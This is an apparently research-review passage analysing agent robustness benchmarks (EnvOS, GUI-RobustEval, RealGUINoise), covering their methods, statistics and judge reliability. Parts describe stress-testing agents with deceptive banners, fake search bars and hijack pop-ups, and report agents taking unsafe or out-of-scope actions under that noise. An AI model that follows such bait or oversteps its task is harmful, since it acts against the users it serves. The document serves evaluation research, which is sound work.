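D-GARA interrupts the agent but leaves the facts of the task unchanged. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) changes those facts while the agent is working. In one task, an agent books a patient into a vaccination session at a clinic. The agent looks up the session's location, and while it is filling in the booking form, the session moves to another clinic. The application doesn't announce the change, but the agent can see the new location if it reopens the page listing the sessions.

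Kadu and colleagues describe such a perturbation as ρ = (δ, τ, c, g):

- δ, the state operator, changes the record. Here it replaces the session's old location in the database with the new one.
- τ, the trigger, decides when. The change happens on the agent's first request to the booking form after the application has served the page with the old location.
- c, the observation channel, determines where the agent can learn of the change, for instance from a panel on the confirmation page.
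- g, the guard, prevents the change from happening twice.

The next state is normally T(s, a), where s is the current state, a is the agent's action and T is the ordinary transition function. When the trigger's condition holds and the guard has not yet blocked it, the next state is δ(T(s, a)) instead. The change happens during the agent's own request, so slow and fast models encounter it at the same point. A change set to occur after 60 seconds could reach them at different points.

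### When an apparent mistake is not the agent's

Suppose the agent books the old clinic. The designer can conclude that it relied on outdated information only if the application served the old location, the page reached the model, and the record then changed before the agent submitted the booking. If the session moved before the agent first opened the page, the agent saw the new location and made some other mistake. If the session moved after the booking, the booking was correct when the agent made it.

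A separate check is needed to confirm that the model received its observations. If the model never received the confirmation page that was supposed to show the new location, the agent did not ignore the update. Kadu and colleagues use "intervention validity" to mean that the intended change happened at the intended point, without side effects. "Evaluation validity" covers whether the model received its observations and whether the evaluator scored the run correctly. Even a complete log cannot show that the model understood what it received.

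These problems occurred during the suite's development. An early trigger required the agent to revisit a page, and in 3 of 12 runs the agent never did, so the planned change never happened. A correct booking in such a run could have been mistaken for a recovery. In another version, the program that classified the runs would have discarded 25 genuine failures as invalid. The team documented eleven defects, seven of which had affected runs already used to judge a model.

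EnvOS therefore checks whether a run is valid before checking whether the agent succeeded. For example, the team replaces a run if the provider's service fails but counts it as a failure if the agent uses up its actions. Of the two main tasks, the clinic experiment replaces a run in which the change never fires, while the insurance experiment counts it as a failure. Replacing these runs limits the score to runs that reached the change, whereas counting them as failures makes the score depend on both robustness and the ability to get that far.

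### Certifying a perturbation before use

Before any model runs, Kadu and colleagues check that the change happens once, at the right request and only to the intended record. They also check that each display agrees with the database, and they feed the evaluator damaged records to see whether it rejects them. A check that cannot run returns "MONITOR ERROR" and blocks the perturbation instead of counting as a pass.

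Two scripts test the task itself. A reference script follows a route that should work, and a deficient script has the weakness that the perturbation should expose. In the booking task, the deficient script uses the first location it reads. For a supplementary set of environments, the team requires these results:

| | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|
| Reference script | Full score | Full score |
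| Deficient script | Full score | Less than full score |

The top row shows that the task is solvable. The bottom row shows that the change makes the deficient script fail, since that script can otherwise do the task.

A perturbation can pass these checks and still be unreasonable. In an earlier version of the clinic task, the session moved when the booking form opened. The original reference script failed because it reread the session's location just before opening the form. The team kept the timing of the move and wrote a new reference script that rereads the location after the form opens. The new script completes the task, but its author knew when the change would come. A careful person who checked the location just before opening the form would book the wrong clinic.

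The form also lists both clinics, so the agent can book the old one without getting an error message. A well-designed booking system would probably reject that booking. The main clinic experiment uses the same timing, so a failure there is weaker evidence of carelessness than it might seem.

### What the experiments found

In September 2026, Kadu and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 on 16 versions of the clinic task, with a limit of 48 actions. The session moved in every run, and only the confirmation page differed. With nothing extra on the page, the agent succeeded in none of the 16 runs. With a reminder and a link to the session's record, it succeeded twice and followed the link in only one run. When the page showed the current location, it succeeded 15 times.

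The agent completed thirteen versions of the task when shown the location but failed them when shown the reminder, and no version had the opposite result. If the two displays were equally good, the probability of a split this one-sided would be 2 × (1/2)¹³, or about 0.0002. Correcting for the paper's twelve planned tests raises this to 0.003. Showing the location clearly helped, though it also saved the agent the steps needed to look it up.

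In the insurance task, the agent must approve either the claim minus the deductible or the policy's reimbursement limit, whichever is smaller. In one case, the claim minus the deductible is 3,931.22 and the limit rises from 1,400 to 3,575 while the agent works, so the correct approval rises to 3,575. In another, the claim minus the deductible is 2,694.51 and the limit rises from 1,550 to 3,050, so the agent should approve 2,694.51 rather than copy the new limit.

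| | Current limit not shown at approval | Current limit shown at approval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Sonnet's gain has a probability of 0.008 by the same test, or 0.08 after correction. Its one failure with the limit on display was a formatting error in the final report, and the approved amount was correct. Gemini's five remaining failures were runs in which it used up its 40 actions without approving anything. With the limit in view, neither model approved an outdated amount. (Gemini also received its screenshots in a different way from the Claude models, so the rows are not a fair ranking.)

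Opus 5 looked up the policy again after the change in all ten runs without the display, but it never booked the right clinic without help. The instructions may explain part of this difference. The insurance instructions call for the limit "as it stands when you approve", whereas the clinic instructions mention only that a page lists where each session runs. The phrase was not enough for Sonnet or Gemini, which had the same instructions. Running the clinic task with a similar phrase would show how much the wording matters for Opus.

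Kadu and colleagues note that they tested only two tasks in one artificial workplace, with one run per model, task version and display. They also caution that the results may not carry over to agents that rely on the screen alone, because the tested agents received page text and a numbered list of elements as well as screenshots. A version using only screenshots failed its readability checks before any model ran.

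More important for a perturbation suite, the main comparisons measure the effect of the display, not the change, because the record changed on both sides of each comparison and no matching set of runs left it unchanged. Each insurance experiment had only four control runs, one without any change and three in which an irrelevant policy changed. All the models passed these runs, which suggests that they could do the unchanged task, but four runs are too few for a reliable clean score.

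The evaluator also makes mistakes. When an AI agent from outside the pipeline produced 39 damaged run records, EnvOS caught 25 and accepted 12 as clean, while simple log checks caught only 4. EnvOS also rejected 3 of 16 valid records. The team disputes 19 of the expected verdicts in this test, but the result is still a reason to keep the raw logs even after a suite passes certification.

### When the change alters the right answer

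In the insurance task, the instruction and success criterion, "approve the smaller of the two amounts", still apply after the limit changes, but the correct figure is different. An evaluator with 1,400 stored as the answer would fail an agent that noticed the change and pass one that didn't. EnvOS instead calculates the answer from the limit in force at approval.

The designer needs a new criterion when the old one no longer determines what the agent should do. The clinic instruction names no location, so the agent can follow the session wherever it moves. It also tells the agent to take the nearest later slot if 15:00 is unavailable, which covers the case where someone else books 15:00 first. If the user had asked for 15:00 at a particular clinic, moving the session would leave no correct booking. The designer would then have to decide whether the agent should follow the session, look for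 another time or ask the user, and the evaluator would have to accept that response.

The kind of fact that changes gives a first indication of whether the correct result changes too. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which agents work through a series of tasks while the environment changes. Its categories include changes to rules, resource locations, permissions, availability and the tools that can complete an operation. If a file moves to another folder, the agent needs a different route, but the correct result usually stays the same. A revised rule or a sold-out item can change the result. If the agent loses a permission it needs, honestly reporting that it can't complete the task may be the only correct outcome.

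*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) can send the agent emails or chat messages with new constraints during a task, to test whether it keeps checking and revises earlier decisions. The criterion must then include the new constraint, either from the start or from the moment it arrives. The instruction should also make clear whose messages count, because an agent that obeys every email is easy to attack. In some tasks, *EgoUseBench* changes the user's request itself. By the definition used here, that is a new task, so the score measures adaptation to the user instead of robustness to the environment.

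When the criterion stays the same but the answer changes, the comparison needs two clean runs. In the example above, the agent should attempt the claim once with a limit of 1,400 throughout and once with 3,575 throughout. If it succeeds both times but fails when the limit changes midway, the change probably caused the failure. If it fails with 3,575 throughout, the new figures may make the task harder.

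## GUI-RobustEval: starting the agent from its own mistakes

Some problems, such as a relocated clinic session or a server error, come from outside the agent. Agents also cause problems themselves when they edit the wrong file, skip a save or misread a page, and then carry on. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced GUI-RobustEval in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* to test whether agents can recover from such mistakes. Each run begins with wrong actions already carried out on the machine and listed in the agent's history. The agent has to notice the problem and finish the original task.

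In GUI-RobustEval, the agent's plan may be wrong, whereas it is still sound after a stray click or a click that fails at random. The wrong steps also appear in the history as the agent's own.

### How the faulty starts are built

Bu and colleagues collected about 1,500 failed OSWorld runs by twelve agents, including o3, UI-TARS, GUI-Owl-7B and three versions of OpenCUA. A multimodal model labelled the failures to show how varied they were. Experts then identified the root cause of each failure, the action that set it off, and assigned it one or more of eleven error types. They also corrected any unrelated mistakes before the root cause.

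Error depth measures how far the faulty run continues before the tested agent takes over. The suite uses depths of 0, 1, 3 and 5. It has 1,216 cases, which would come from 304 failed runs if each run appears at every depth. To create a case, the test program restores a snapshot, then replays the corrected steps followed by the faulty ones. It stores each step as a short description with a mouse or keyboard command, and rewrites it in the format of whichever agent takes over.

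In one case, the task is to save CPU statistics to a file on the desktop. In the faulty run, the agent types a valid command that saves the file in the home folder instead, so the terminal may not show anything wrong.

Annotators confirmed that the replay reproduces each faulty state, but the paper describes no check that the agent can still repair it. Repair may be impossible if, for example, the faulty run has overwritten the only copy of a file.

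The paper also describes depth 0 in two ways. In the description of the replay, the agent takes over directly after the root cause, but in the experimental set-up, depth 0 is a verified correct start with no mistake. An example in the conference slides by Bu and colleagues fits the second description. The user wants Chrome to stop opening funbrain.com at start-up. The earlier agent has already selected the right setting, but instead of stopping, it selects a different start-up option and goes into the search-engine settings. At depth 5, the tested agent takes over after five of these unneeded steps, so depth seems to count wrong steps. On that reading, depth 0 is the clean run.

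### Noticing an error and recovering from it

The error-awareness rate is the share of cases in which the agent recognises the earlier mistake in its first written thought after takeover. Qwen3-VL-Plus judges this, and its judgments matched people's on at least 96% of the samples checked for each of three agents. The post-error success rate is the share of cases in which the agent completes the task.

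Suppose an agent takes over the CPU task and writes that the report is in the wrong folder, but then moves a different file to the desktop. It counts as aware of the mistake but fails the task. If it did this every time, it would have an awareness rate of 100% and a success rate of zero. Another agent might not mention the mistake at first, then look at the desktop two steps later, find no file and run the command again with the full path. It succeeds but counts as unaware, because the judge reads only the first thought.

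The results below are percentages averaged over three runs. Newer models outperform all the models listed. Bu and colleagues trained RoTS-7B and RoTS-32B themselves.

| | Awareness | Success at depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 65.4 | 55.1 | 46.1 | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| RoTS-32B | 58.8 | 49.7 | 41.8 | 36.5 | 33.2 |
| RoTS-7B | 51.9 | 43.5 | 36.6 | 30.1 | 26.7 |
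| OpenCUA-32B | 50.3 | 45.5 | 37.2 | 28.6 | 25.9 |
| OpenCUA-7B | 46.3 | 40.7 | 30.3 | 23.3 | 19.0 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 38.0 | 39.6 | 34.2 | 27.8 | 23.3 |
| Jedi-7B with GPT 5.1 | 34.6 | 55.8 | 44.2 | 32.2 | 29.1 |
| GPT 5.1 | 33.9 | 23.4 | 16.5 | 13.1 | 11.2 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 5.9 | 28.7 | 15.6 | 8.1 | 10.4 |

By depth 5, the agents had lost between a third and nearly two thirds of their depth-0 successes. (The paper prints a 53% loss for OpenCUA-32B, but its own scores give 43%.)

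Agents can recover from an error without being aware of it, as Bu and colleagues measure awareness, although they call awareness a prerequisite for recovery. GUI-Owl-7B recognised the error in 5.9% of cases but succeeded in at least 8.1% at every depth. OpenCUA-7B also recognised more errors than UI-TARS-1.5-7B but recovered from fewer.

Adding Jedi-7B, a model that finds elements on the screen for GPT 5.1, more than doubled success and left awareness almost unchanged. Bu and colleagues conclude that the pair recovers more effectively with the same awareness. But better clicking in general would explain most of the difference, since the gap in success already exists at depth 0 and both agents lose about half their successes by depth 5.

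The awareness rate also needs a control for false alarms, because an agent that began every takeover by announcing an earlier mistake would score 100%. During an ordinary OSWorld task, one of the RoTS models mistook a half-loaded page for the wrong page and went back twice unnecessarily. If depth 0 is a correct start, any earlier mistake an agent reports there is a false alarm, and the suite's results could include a separate false-alarm rate. The paper gives only one awareness figure per model.

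### Recovery by type of error

The averages below cover five agents and all four depths. A run can have several labels.

| Error type | What went wrong | Runs | Average success (%) | RoTS-32B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing error | Wrong text, often in the wrong place | 21 | 45.4 | 54.8 |
| Incorrect UI element | Wrong button or menu item | 64 | 43.1 | 52.3 |
| Ineffective action | The action changed nothing | 68 | 42.6 | 53.9 |
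| Grounding failure | Right target, inaccurate click or drag | 105 | 35.2 | 42.7 |
| Missed step | For example, no save | 67 | 28.6 | 38.2 |
| Incorrect tool usage | Unsuitable shortcut or command | 50 | 23.1 | 30.8 |
| Lack of knowledge | Poor strategy for the application | 31 | 22.9 | 33.4 |
| Incorrect parameter | Wrong value or option | 36 | 22.8 | 31.4 |
| Misunderstood objective | Pursued a different goal | 23 | 16.7 | 24.1 |
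| Wrong target | Wrong file, column or slide | 40 | 12.7 | 20.9 |
| Failure to terminate | Carried on when the task was done or impossible | 13 | 11.1 | 17.4 |

Agents recovered most often from slips that tend to be visible in the next screenshot, and least often when they had misjudged the task or their progress in earlier steps. Differences in task difficulty may explain part of this. For example, an agent is more likely to edit the wrong column in a crowded spreadsheet, and that task is also harder from a clean start. Comparing each error type with clean runs of the same tasks would separate the effect of the error from the difficulty of the task.

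Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) used hints to find out where recovery fails in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*. Six agents took over their own failed runs on MyPCBench's tasks, which average about 60 steps. GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3 had 383 cases between them. They recovered in 69 without help and in 93 when warned that an earlier step was wrong. When the hint also named the step, the application and the type of error, they recovered in 141. The agents thus had more trouble locating a mistake than suspecting one, and even with the fullest hint they failed in 63% of cases. This method measures the value of noticing an error without relying on what the agent writes.

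### What training on recoveries changed

Bu and colleagues generated training data with robustness-driven trajectory synthesis (RoTS). For each of 20,000 tasks, an agent makes four attempts, which the program stores as a branching tree and then expands for 32 rounds. On successful branches, it finds states where a critic model rates many of the agent's possible next actions as wrong, and restarts the agent there to produce new errors. On failed branches, it returns to an error and has a model continue from it with advice from neighbouring attempts. A filter removes the wrong steps, so the trained model learns only from correct ones.

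The team used 800,000 of these steps, a tenth of which corrected an earlier error, to train two sizes of the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-VL. On OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld, RoTS-32B solved 47.4% of tasks on average and 33.8% in all four runs (pass^4), compared with 34.1% and 15.5% for OpenCUA-32B. RoTS-32B also solved 39.1% of the 154 Windows tasks in WindowsAgentArena, compared with 32.9% for Jedi-7B with GPT-4o, the best of the other listed agents.

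Most of this gain may not come from the recovery steps, because Qwen2.5-VL-32B solved only 3.9% of OSWorld tasks before training and nine tenths of the data taught ordinary steps. The table above also measures gains by error type against other agents, not against the model before training.

A smaller experiment isolates the effect of recovery data. With 100,000 training steps in total, making a tenth of them recoveries raised the 7B model's success on GUI-RobustEval from 12.1% to 22.1%, and on OSWorld from 18.5% to 21.4%. More was not better, since a share of 30% lowered OSWorld success to 14.8%. (A chart in the same paper puts the OSWorld score without recovery data at 17.1%, not 18.5%.)

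The source of the mistakes in the training data also mattered. When Bu and colleagues added examples of people correcting their own errors to recorded human demonstrations, success on GUI-RobustEval rose only from 10.4% to 11.5%. Adding corrections of agents' errors instead raised it to 19.5%. This is good evidence that agents' mistakes differ from people's, and a reason to build tests from real agent runs. However, the comparison somewhat favours the agents' errors, because versions of OpenCUA and UI-TARS supplied mistakes for both the training data and the test.

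Hu and colleagues found a similar effect in a newer model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Training on recoveries raised the rate at which it recovered from its own failures from 0.35% to 10.33%, while training on an equal amount of clean demonstrations left it at 0.35%.

### When the mistakes belong to another agent

GUI-RobustEval uses real errors, but most were not made by the agent being tested. An agent that always saves its work may have to continue a run in which the work wasn't saved, and it is never tested on the mistakes it would actually make.

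The selection of cases also affects comparisons between agents. OpenCUA-32B and GUI-Owl-7B were among the twelve sources of cases, so the pool includes tasks they failed. The RoTS models were not sources, so no tasks were selected for being hard for them. Reporting each agent's score without the cases drawn from its own failures would remove the disadvantage to OpenCUA-32B and GUI-Owl-7B.

Taking over an unfamiliar history may itself lower an agent's performance. *AndroidFlux* (Lim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) measured this on phones by restoring recorded runs just before and just after the first error. GUI-Owl-7B completed 56.7% of tasks from the beginning, 40.4% when it took over before the error and 27.2% when it took over after it, so the takeover accounted for more than half of the drop. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.5%, 62.2% and 58.3% in the same conditions, so the takeover alone did not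 lower its score. Every depth in GUI-RobustEval involves a takeover, so depth 0 is the right baseline for measuring the effect of an error, rather than the agent's ordinary OSWorld score.

Seeing the history of a failed run can hurt an agent's performance more than starting from the damaged machine alone. In the terminal tasks of Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), models did worse when they started from the state left by a weaker model's failed run, and worst when they also received the full list of that model's actions.

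It also matters whether the history presents the mistake as the agent's own. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own answer. Across 14 models, the chance of a correct answer was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error was in the model's own answer. The problems were text-only, but the result suggests that telling an agent "a previous agent did this" could make recovery easier. GUI-RobustEval avoids giving that help by writing the faulty steps in the tested agent's format.

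Hu and colleagues included a task only if the agent had failed it three times from a clean start, so a low recovery rate may just mean that the task was too hard for the agent. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) instead started from runs in which the tested agent had succeeded, then drove them off course. They replayed the rest of the successful run to check whether the agent had returned to the earlier state. Agents rarely went back unprompted, and explicit recovery instructions raised the rate by about 18 percentage points on average. An agent can also repair the damage without going back, so this test measures something narrower than task success.

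### Depth and the steps that remain

The 50-step limit includes the replayed steps. After a correct start of 10 steps, an agent has 40 steps left at depth 0 and 35 at depth 5, and it may need several of those 35 to undo the extra mistakes. After a correct start of 35 steps, it has 15 left at depth 0 and 10 at depth 5.

The step limit probably explains only a small part of the decline with depth. Raising RoTS-7B's limit from 15 steps to 50 on ordinary OSWorld tasks added 4.6 points, but its success rate fell by 16.8 points between depths 0 and 5. Still, giving the agent a fresh allowance of steps after takeover, as Hu and colleagues did, removes the problem with little extra effort.

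A depth of five is also shallow for long tasks. In the runs that Hu and colleagues studied, errors stayed hidden for a median of 17 steps. They tested depths up to 25 with agents that kept only the latest 20 screenshots, and recoveries fell from 5 of 247 cases at depth 20 to none of 180 at depth 25. They attribute this largely to agents losing the screenshot that showed the mistake. But the number of recoveries is small, and if both depths were equally hard, all five would still fall at depth 20 about 6% of the time. Varying the number of screenshots kept while holding the depth at 10 would test their explanation directly.

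## RealGUINoise: 42 kinds of interface noise on web and mobile

AgentHijack has nine disturbances and StressWeb has six. RealGUINoise, by Wu and colleagues, is broader, with 42 types of what they call interface noise, from shrunken text to an incoming phone call. It has 207 tasks, 172 on websites and 35 on Android phones, or only about five per noise type. Agents attempt each task three times in a clean environment and three times with noise, with at most ten steps per run.

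### Four groups of noise

| Group | What it disturbs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | How the page looks and what is visible | Very small text; a large cookie banner; a pop-up with a tiny close button |
| Temporal | Timing and continuity | Slow loading; a sudden jump to an unrelated page; a call that fills the phone's screen |
| Behavioural | How the user has to operate the page | A captcha; sideways scrolling; menus that open only when the pointer hovers |
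| Logical | What the content means | Text in a regional dialect; misleading labels; deceptive cues about what to click |

These groups don't always match where the noise enters. For example, one "visual" type is a transparent frame laid over the page that catches clicks meant for the buttons beneath it, so an agent can read the page perfectly and still fail.

To build the web tasks, Wu and colleagues saved snapshots of real sites such as Amazon, the BBC and Wikipedia and served them from a local server. They wrote each noise type as a module of HTML, CSS and JavaScript, which a program inserts into the saved pages. For the phone tasks, they changed the source code of five open-source apps and compiled separate noisy versions. The test program installs the clean or noisy version before a task and uninstalls it afterwards, which clears the app's data. Because the noise is part of the page or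 app, an agent can click or close it, which it can't do with AgentHijack's pop-ups.

In the snapshots, buttons that need the original site's server often don't work. The judge model is told to ignore the errors or empty pages that often follow a click on "Add to Cart" or "Submit", but the published description mentions no such instruction for the agent. Even in the clean environment, the agent may click the right button, see an error and start looking for another way to complete the task.

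An agent can also leave the snapshot. In one published example, the successful clean run took its answer from the real Google results page, which can change between runs and contains none of the suite's noise. Blocking outside traffic, as AgentHijack does in one of its disturbances, would prevent this.

### Results by agent

Wu and colleagues tested seven agent frameworks, the programs that pass observations to a model and carry out its actions. Most ran on GPT-5.5 and one on Claude Opus 4.8. Newer models have since overtaken both. The scores below are pass@3, the percentage of tasks solved at least once in three runs.

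| | Clean | With noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Operating Computer (web) | 85.6 | 71.4 | 16.6 |
| WebVoyager (web) | 31.3 | 17.9 | 42.9 |
| Mobile-Agent-E (phone) | 40.0 | 25.7 | 35.8 |
| AppAgent (phone) | 40.0 | 8.6 | 78.6 |

WebVoyager here refers to an agent, not the benchmark of the same name. The web agent OpenManus had the smallest relative drop, at 13.8%. These drops probably understate how much the noise hurts performance, since pass@3 doesn't reflect a loss of consistency.

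The web agents may not have faced the same tasks. Wu and colleagues ran each "compatible" pair of agent and task, and none of the four web scores above corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 172. WebVoyager's scores, for example, would fit 21 and 12 tasks out of 67. If the sets differ, one agent's score may have dropped more than another's partly because its tasks were different.

The phone scores are consistent with the full set of 35 tasks. Each agent solved 14 tasks without noise. With noise, Mobile-Agent-E solved nine and AppAgent solved three. Wu and colleagues conclude that a clean score doesn't reliably reflect robustness. That is plausible, but this pair of agents provides modest evidence for it. If the two agents were equally good under noise and the tasks were independent, a gap of six or more tasks would appear about 11% of the time.

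For visual noise, Wu and colleagues report the drop for all seven frameworks:

| | What the model receives | How it selects a target | Relative drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenManus | Messages and tool output | Tool calls | 6.2 |
| Claude Computer Use | Screenshot | Coordinates | 6.6 |
| Self-Operating Computer | Screenshot | Coordinates | 10.1 |
| Mobile-Agent-E | Screenshot, recognised text and icons | Coordinates | 12.5 |
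| WebVoyager | Annotated screenshot, element text | Elements | 20.0 |
| Browser-Use | Screenshot, page structure | Elements | 41.4 |
| AppAgent | Labelled screenshot, XML layout | Elements | 62.5 |

OpenManus receives no screenshots, so a change of font or colour can hardly affect it. Among the other six agents, every one that picks coordinates lost less performance than every one that picks an element from a list, possibly because the list no longer matches the screen once a banner covers part of the page. But with six agents, a split this clean in either direction would happen by chance one time in ten, and the agents differ in many other ways. Wu and colleagues call the pattern exploratory. Running one framework with both selection methods would be a better test.

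### Results by group

Temporal noise lowered pass@3 by 35.3% in relative terms, logical noise by 26.7%, behavioural noise by 23.1% and visual noise by 16.0%. StressWeb gives some support to the finding that visual noise does the least damage, as its visual distortion did much less damage than its double-click rule.

The phone results show the same contrast on a small scale. Under visual noise, Mobile-Agent-E dropped 12.5% and AppAgent 62.5%. These figures imply that each agent had eight clean successes, of which Mobile-Agent-E kept seven and AppAgent three. On the remaining phone tasks, which have temporal or behavioural noise, each agent had six clean successes. Mobile-Agent-E kept two and AppAgent none.

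The high figure for temporal noise may partly reflect tasks that agents had no way to finish. In "Retry Loop" noise, a page fails to load and its retry button always leads to the same failure. Another type blocks the requested page with an error. An agent might get around these by reloading or finding the information elsewhere, but it isn't clear from the descriptions that either would work.

Wu and colleagues ran a pilot study to check that people could solve the noisy tasks. Four members of the research team attempted a sample before looking at any agent's run. They were asked to report any task that the noise made impossible, so that the team could revise or exclude it. They completed all the tasks within ten steps. The sample covered all four groups, but not necessarily all 42 types. Having a person finish at least one task of every type would take little extra work.

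Results for individual noise types are much less certain. The drop ranged from almost nothing for a blurred grey page to 100% for an incoming call. The call is one of seven phone types, so it was tested on about five tasks. That makes about ten attempts across the two agents, if each set of three runs counts as one attempt. Across all seven types, the agents succeeded in 12 of 70 attempts under noise. At that rate, a type no harder than the others would have no successes about 15% of the time, so chance alone would produce roughly one 100% drop among the seven.

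An agent that hands a captcha to its user would pass in GUI-Robust but fail in RealGUINoise. In GUI-Robust, the correct response is to report the captcha to a person, but the RealGUINoise judge fails any agent that gives up before attempting the correct action.

### What fits into ten steps

In one shopping task, the agent had to search for a white dress and report the name of a product. It did this in a few steps in the clean run. In the noisy run, it clicked a deceptive banner and landed on a page stating that the agent had been hijacked. It searched that page's source code for the dress, gave up, returned to the original tab and entered the search correctly, but then reached the limit.

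The agent had recovered, though slowly and by an odd route, but it got the same score as one that never escaped the banner. Setting a generous limit and reporting the number of steps separately would show whether an agent recovers and how long it takes.

The ten-step limit also lets agents do more in some frameworks than in others. RealGUINoise counts each cycle of observing, deciding and acting as one step, and some frameworks can carry out a compound operation in a single cycle. Wu and colleagues therefore advise against comparing raw step counts between agents, but they apply the same limit to all of them.

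### Safety under noise

An agent can finish a task and still do something harmful on the way, so RealGUINoise also gives each run a safety score of 1 if it contains no unsafe actions and 0 otherwise. Many tasks have their own list of unsafe actions and consequences. For the others, the judge decides whether the agent stayed within the task and avoided risky behaviour. A page with the words "You are hijacked!" replaces the harmful consequence, so no real harm occurs.

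Claude Computer Use's share of safe runs fell from 98.6% to 78.6%, the largest decline among the web agents, even though visual noise barely lowered its task success. Mobile-Agent-E's share fell from 100% to 80.0%, and AppAgent's from 100% to 54.3%.

The near-perfect safety scores on clean pages are weak evidence that agents are cautious, because an agent can't click a deceptive banner on a page that has none. Noise adds opportunities for unsafe behaviour as well as making the task harder, so how far the score falls depends on how many of the noise types contain deceptive elements. To find out whether disturbance alone makes agents careless, a suite would need to report safety separately for noise without such elements, such as small text or slow loading.

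Some of the bait, such as fake search bars and misleading video thumbnails, closely resembles deceptive design. Wu and colleagues call these types "deception-adjacent" and don't claim that all their noise is benign. Like AgentHijack's pop-up messages, the bait does not depend on the agent under test. But a single average over all 42 types combines different weaknesses, such as falling for a fake search bar and being unable to read small text.

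### The Action Difference Rate

The Action Difference Rate (ADR) measures how much the agent's steps under noise differ from its steps in a clean run of the same task. Pass@3 and the safety score don't measure how the agent reached its result. Wu and colleagues modelled ADR on word error rate, which speech researchers use to compare a transcript with what someone said.

The judge treats every step as a triple: the relevant state before the action, the action, and the relevant state after it. It aligns the two runs and counts the fewest edits that turn the clean sequence into the noisy one. With S substituted steps, D deleted steps, I inserted steps and N steps in the clean run:

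ADR = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose an agent's clean run has four steps: type "white dress" into the search box, press the search button, open the first result and report its name. Here are three possible runs under noise:

| Run under noise | S | D | I | ADR | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spends five steps on a wrong page and a pop-up, then does all four steps | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.25 | Success |
| Types, presses search, then declares the task impossible | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | Failure |
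| Does nothing | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.00 | Failure |

The run that recovers has the highest ADR, and the one that gives up early has the lowest. ADR therefore can't measure robustness unless it is read alongside the run's result.

The agents show the same pattern. Self-Operating Computer had the highest average ADR, at 1.34, and the highest success rate under noise. AppAgent had the lowest of both, with an ADR of 0.79. The pattern also holds within Mobile-Agent-E's results. Its ADR was 1.69 under visual noise, where it kept seven of its eight successes. Under temporal and behavioural noise, where it kept two of six, its ADR was 0.34 and 0.32 respectively.

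ADR also depends on task length. With a limit of ten steps, the judge never needs more than ten edits, so ADR can't exceed 10/N. The maximum is 5 for a task with a two-step clean run but only about 1.1 for one with a nine-step clean run, so short tasks can dominate an average.

The reference run may be a failed one. The phone agents failed 21 of their 35 clean tasks, and Wu and colleagues keep failed runs in the calculation. An agent that fails in the clean environment but happens to find the right route under noise gets a high ADR because it improved.

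Wu and colleagues also calculated ADR for only the pairs in which both runs succeeded. The average was still 0.81, which they take as a sign that success can conceal "substantial instability". However, an agent rarely takes the same steps twice even when nothing has changed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* measures trajectory consistency as a separate property, comparing how often and in what order an agent takes each action across runs under identical conditions. RealGUINoise lacks such a baseline, though the three clean runs of each task could supply one. If two clean runs differed by 0.6 on average, noise would account for only about a quarter of the 0.81.

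The baseline could be lower, judging by one noise type. Adding a shadow to the text gave an ADR of only 0.24 among successful pairs, and that figure includes any variation that would have occurred without the noise. A pop-up with a tiny close button gave 1.60. Unless the shadow tasks were unusually predictable, noise probably explains much of the difference for the more disruptive types.

### Checking the judge against people

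GPT-5.5 produces all three measures from the task, the reference answer and the full record of actions and screenshots. It is instructed to ignore the agent's own claim of success. Using a model makes sense here because a saved web page has no database for an evaluator to inspect, and *AgentRewardBench* (2025) found that fixed rules reject many web runs that experts accept.

In the pilot study, the four team members also labelled a sample of agent runs and settled their disagreements by discussion. The judge agreed with their labels in 94.44% of cases on success and 97.22% on safety. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.88 for success and 0.84 for safety.

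All four figures fit a sample of 36 cases, with two disagreements on success and one on safety, although a multiple of 36 would fit equally well. If the sample was 36, the true agreement rate on success could plausibly be from 82% to 98%. The kappa for safety implies that only three or four of the 36 cases were unsafe in anyone's view, so there is very little evidence that the judge can recognise unsafe behaviour.

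Agreement in comparable work is often lower. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an elaborate judge for web runs that reached a kappa of 0.64 on one set of runs and 0.58 on another. On the second set, agreement between people was only 0.53 to 0.57. RealGUINoise's tasks should be easier to judge because they are short and have a reference answer. Its annotators also belonged to the team that built the suite.

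The choice of judge can change the conclusions. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 combinations of model and judging method on 931 phone runs that people had labelled. The judges' accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%, and the choice of judge moved agents by up to 13 places in a ranking.

Wrongly accepted failures matter more under best-of-three scoring, because one is enough to count the task as solved. If a judge accepts 5% of failed runs and its errors are independent, it will credit 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, of the tasks that an agent failed three times. AppAgent's result suggests that the GPT-5.5 judge was stricter than this, at least on phones. Even if all three of AppAgent's successes under noise were false, the judge's error rate would be only about 3% per run.

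GPT-5.5 may also be too lenient when it judges agents that mostly run on GPT-5.5. Wang and colleagues found no systematic leniency by judges towards their own model family. Their GPT-5-mini judge accepted its own family's failures 2.1 percentage points more often than expected, which was well within the margin of error, and a Qwen judge was harsher on its own family. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for iPhone agents, a Gemini judge agreed with people slightly better than a GPT judge did on 32 runs by GPT-5.4 Mini.

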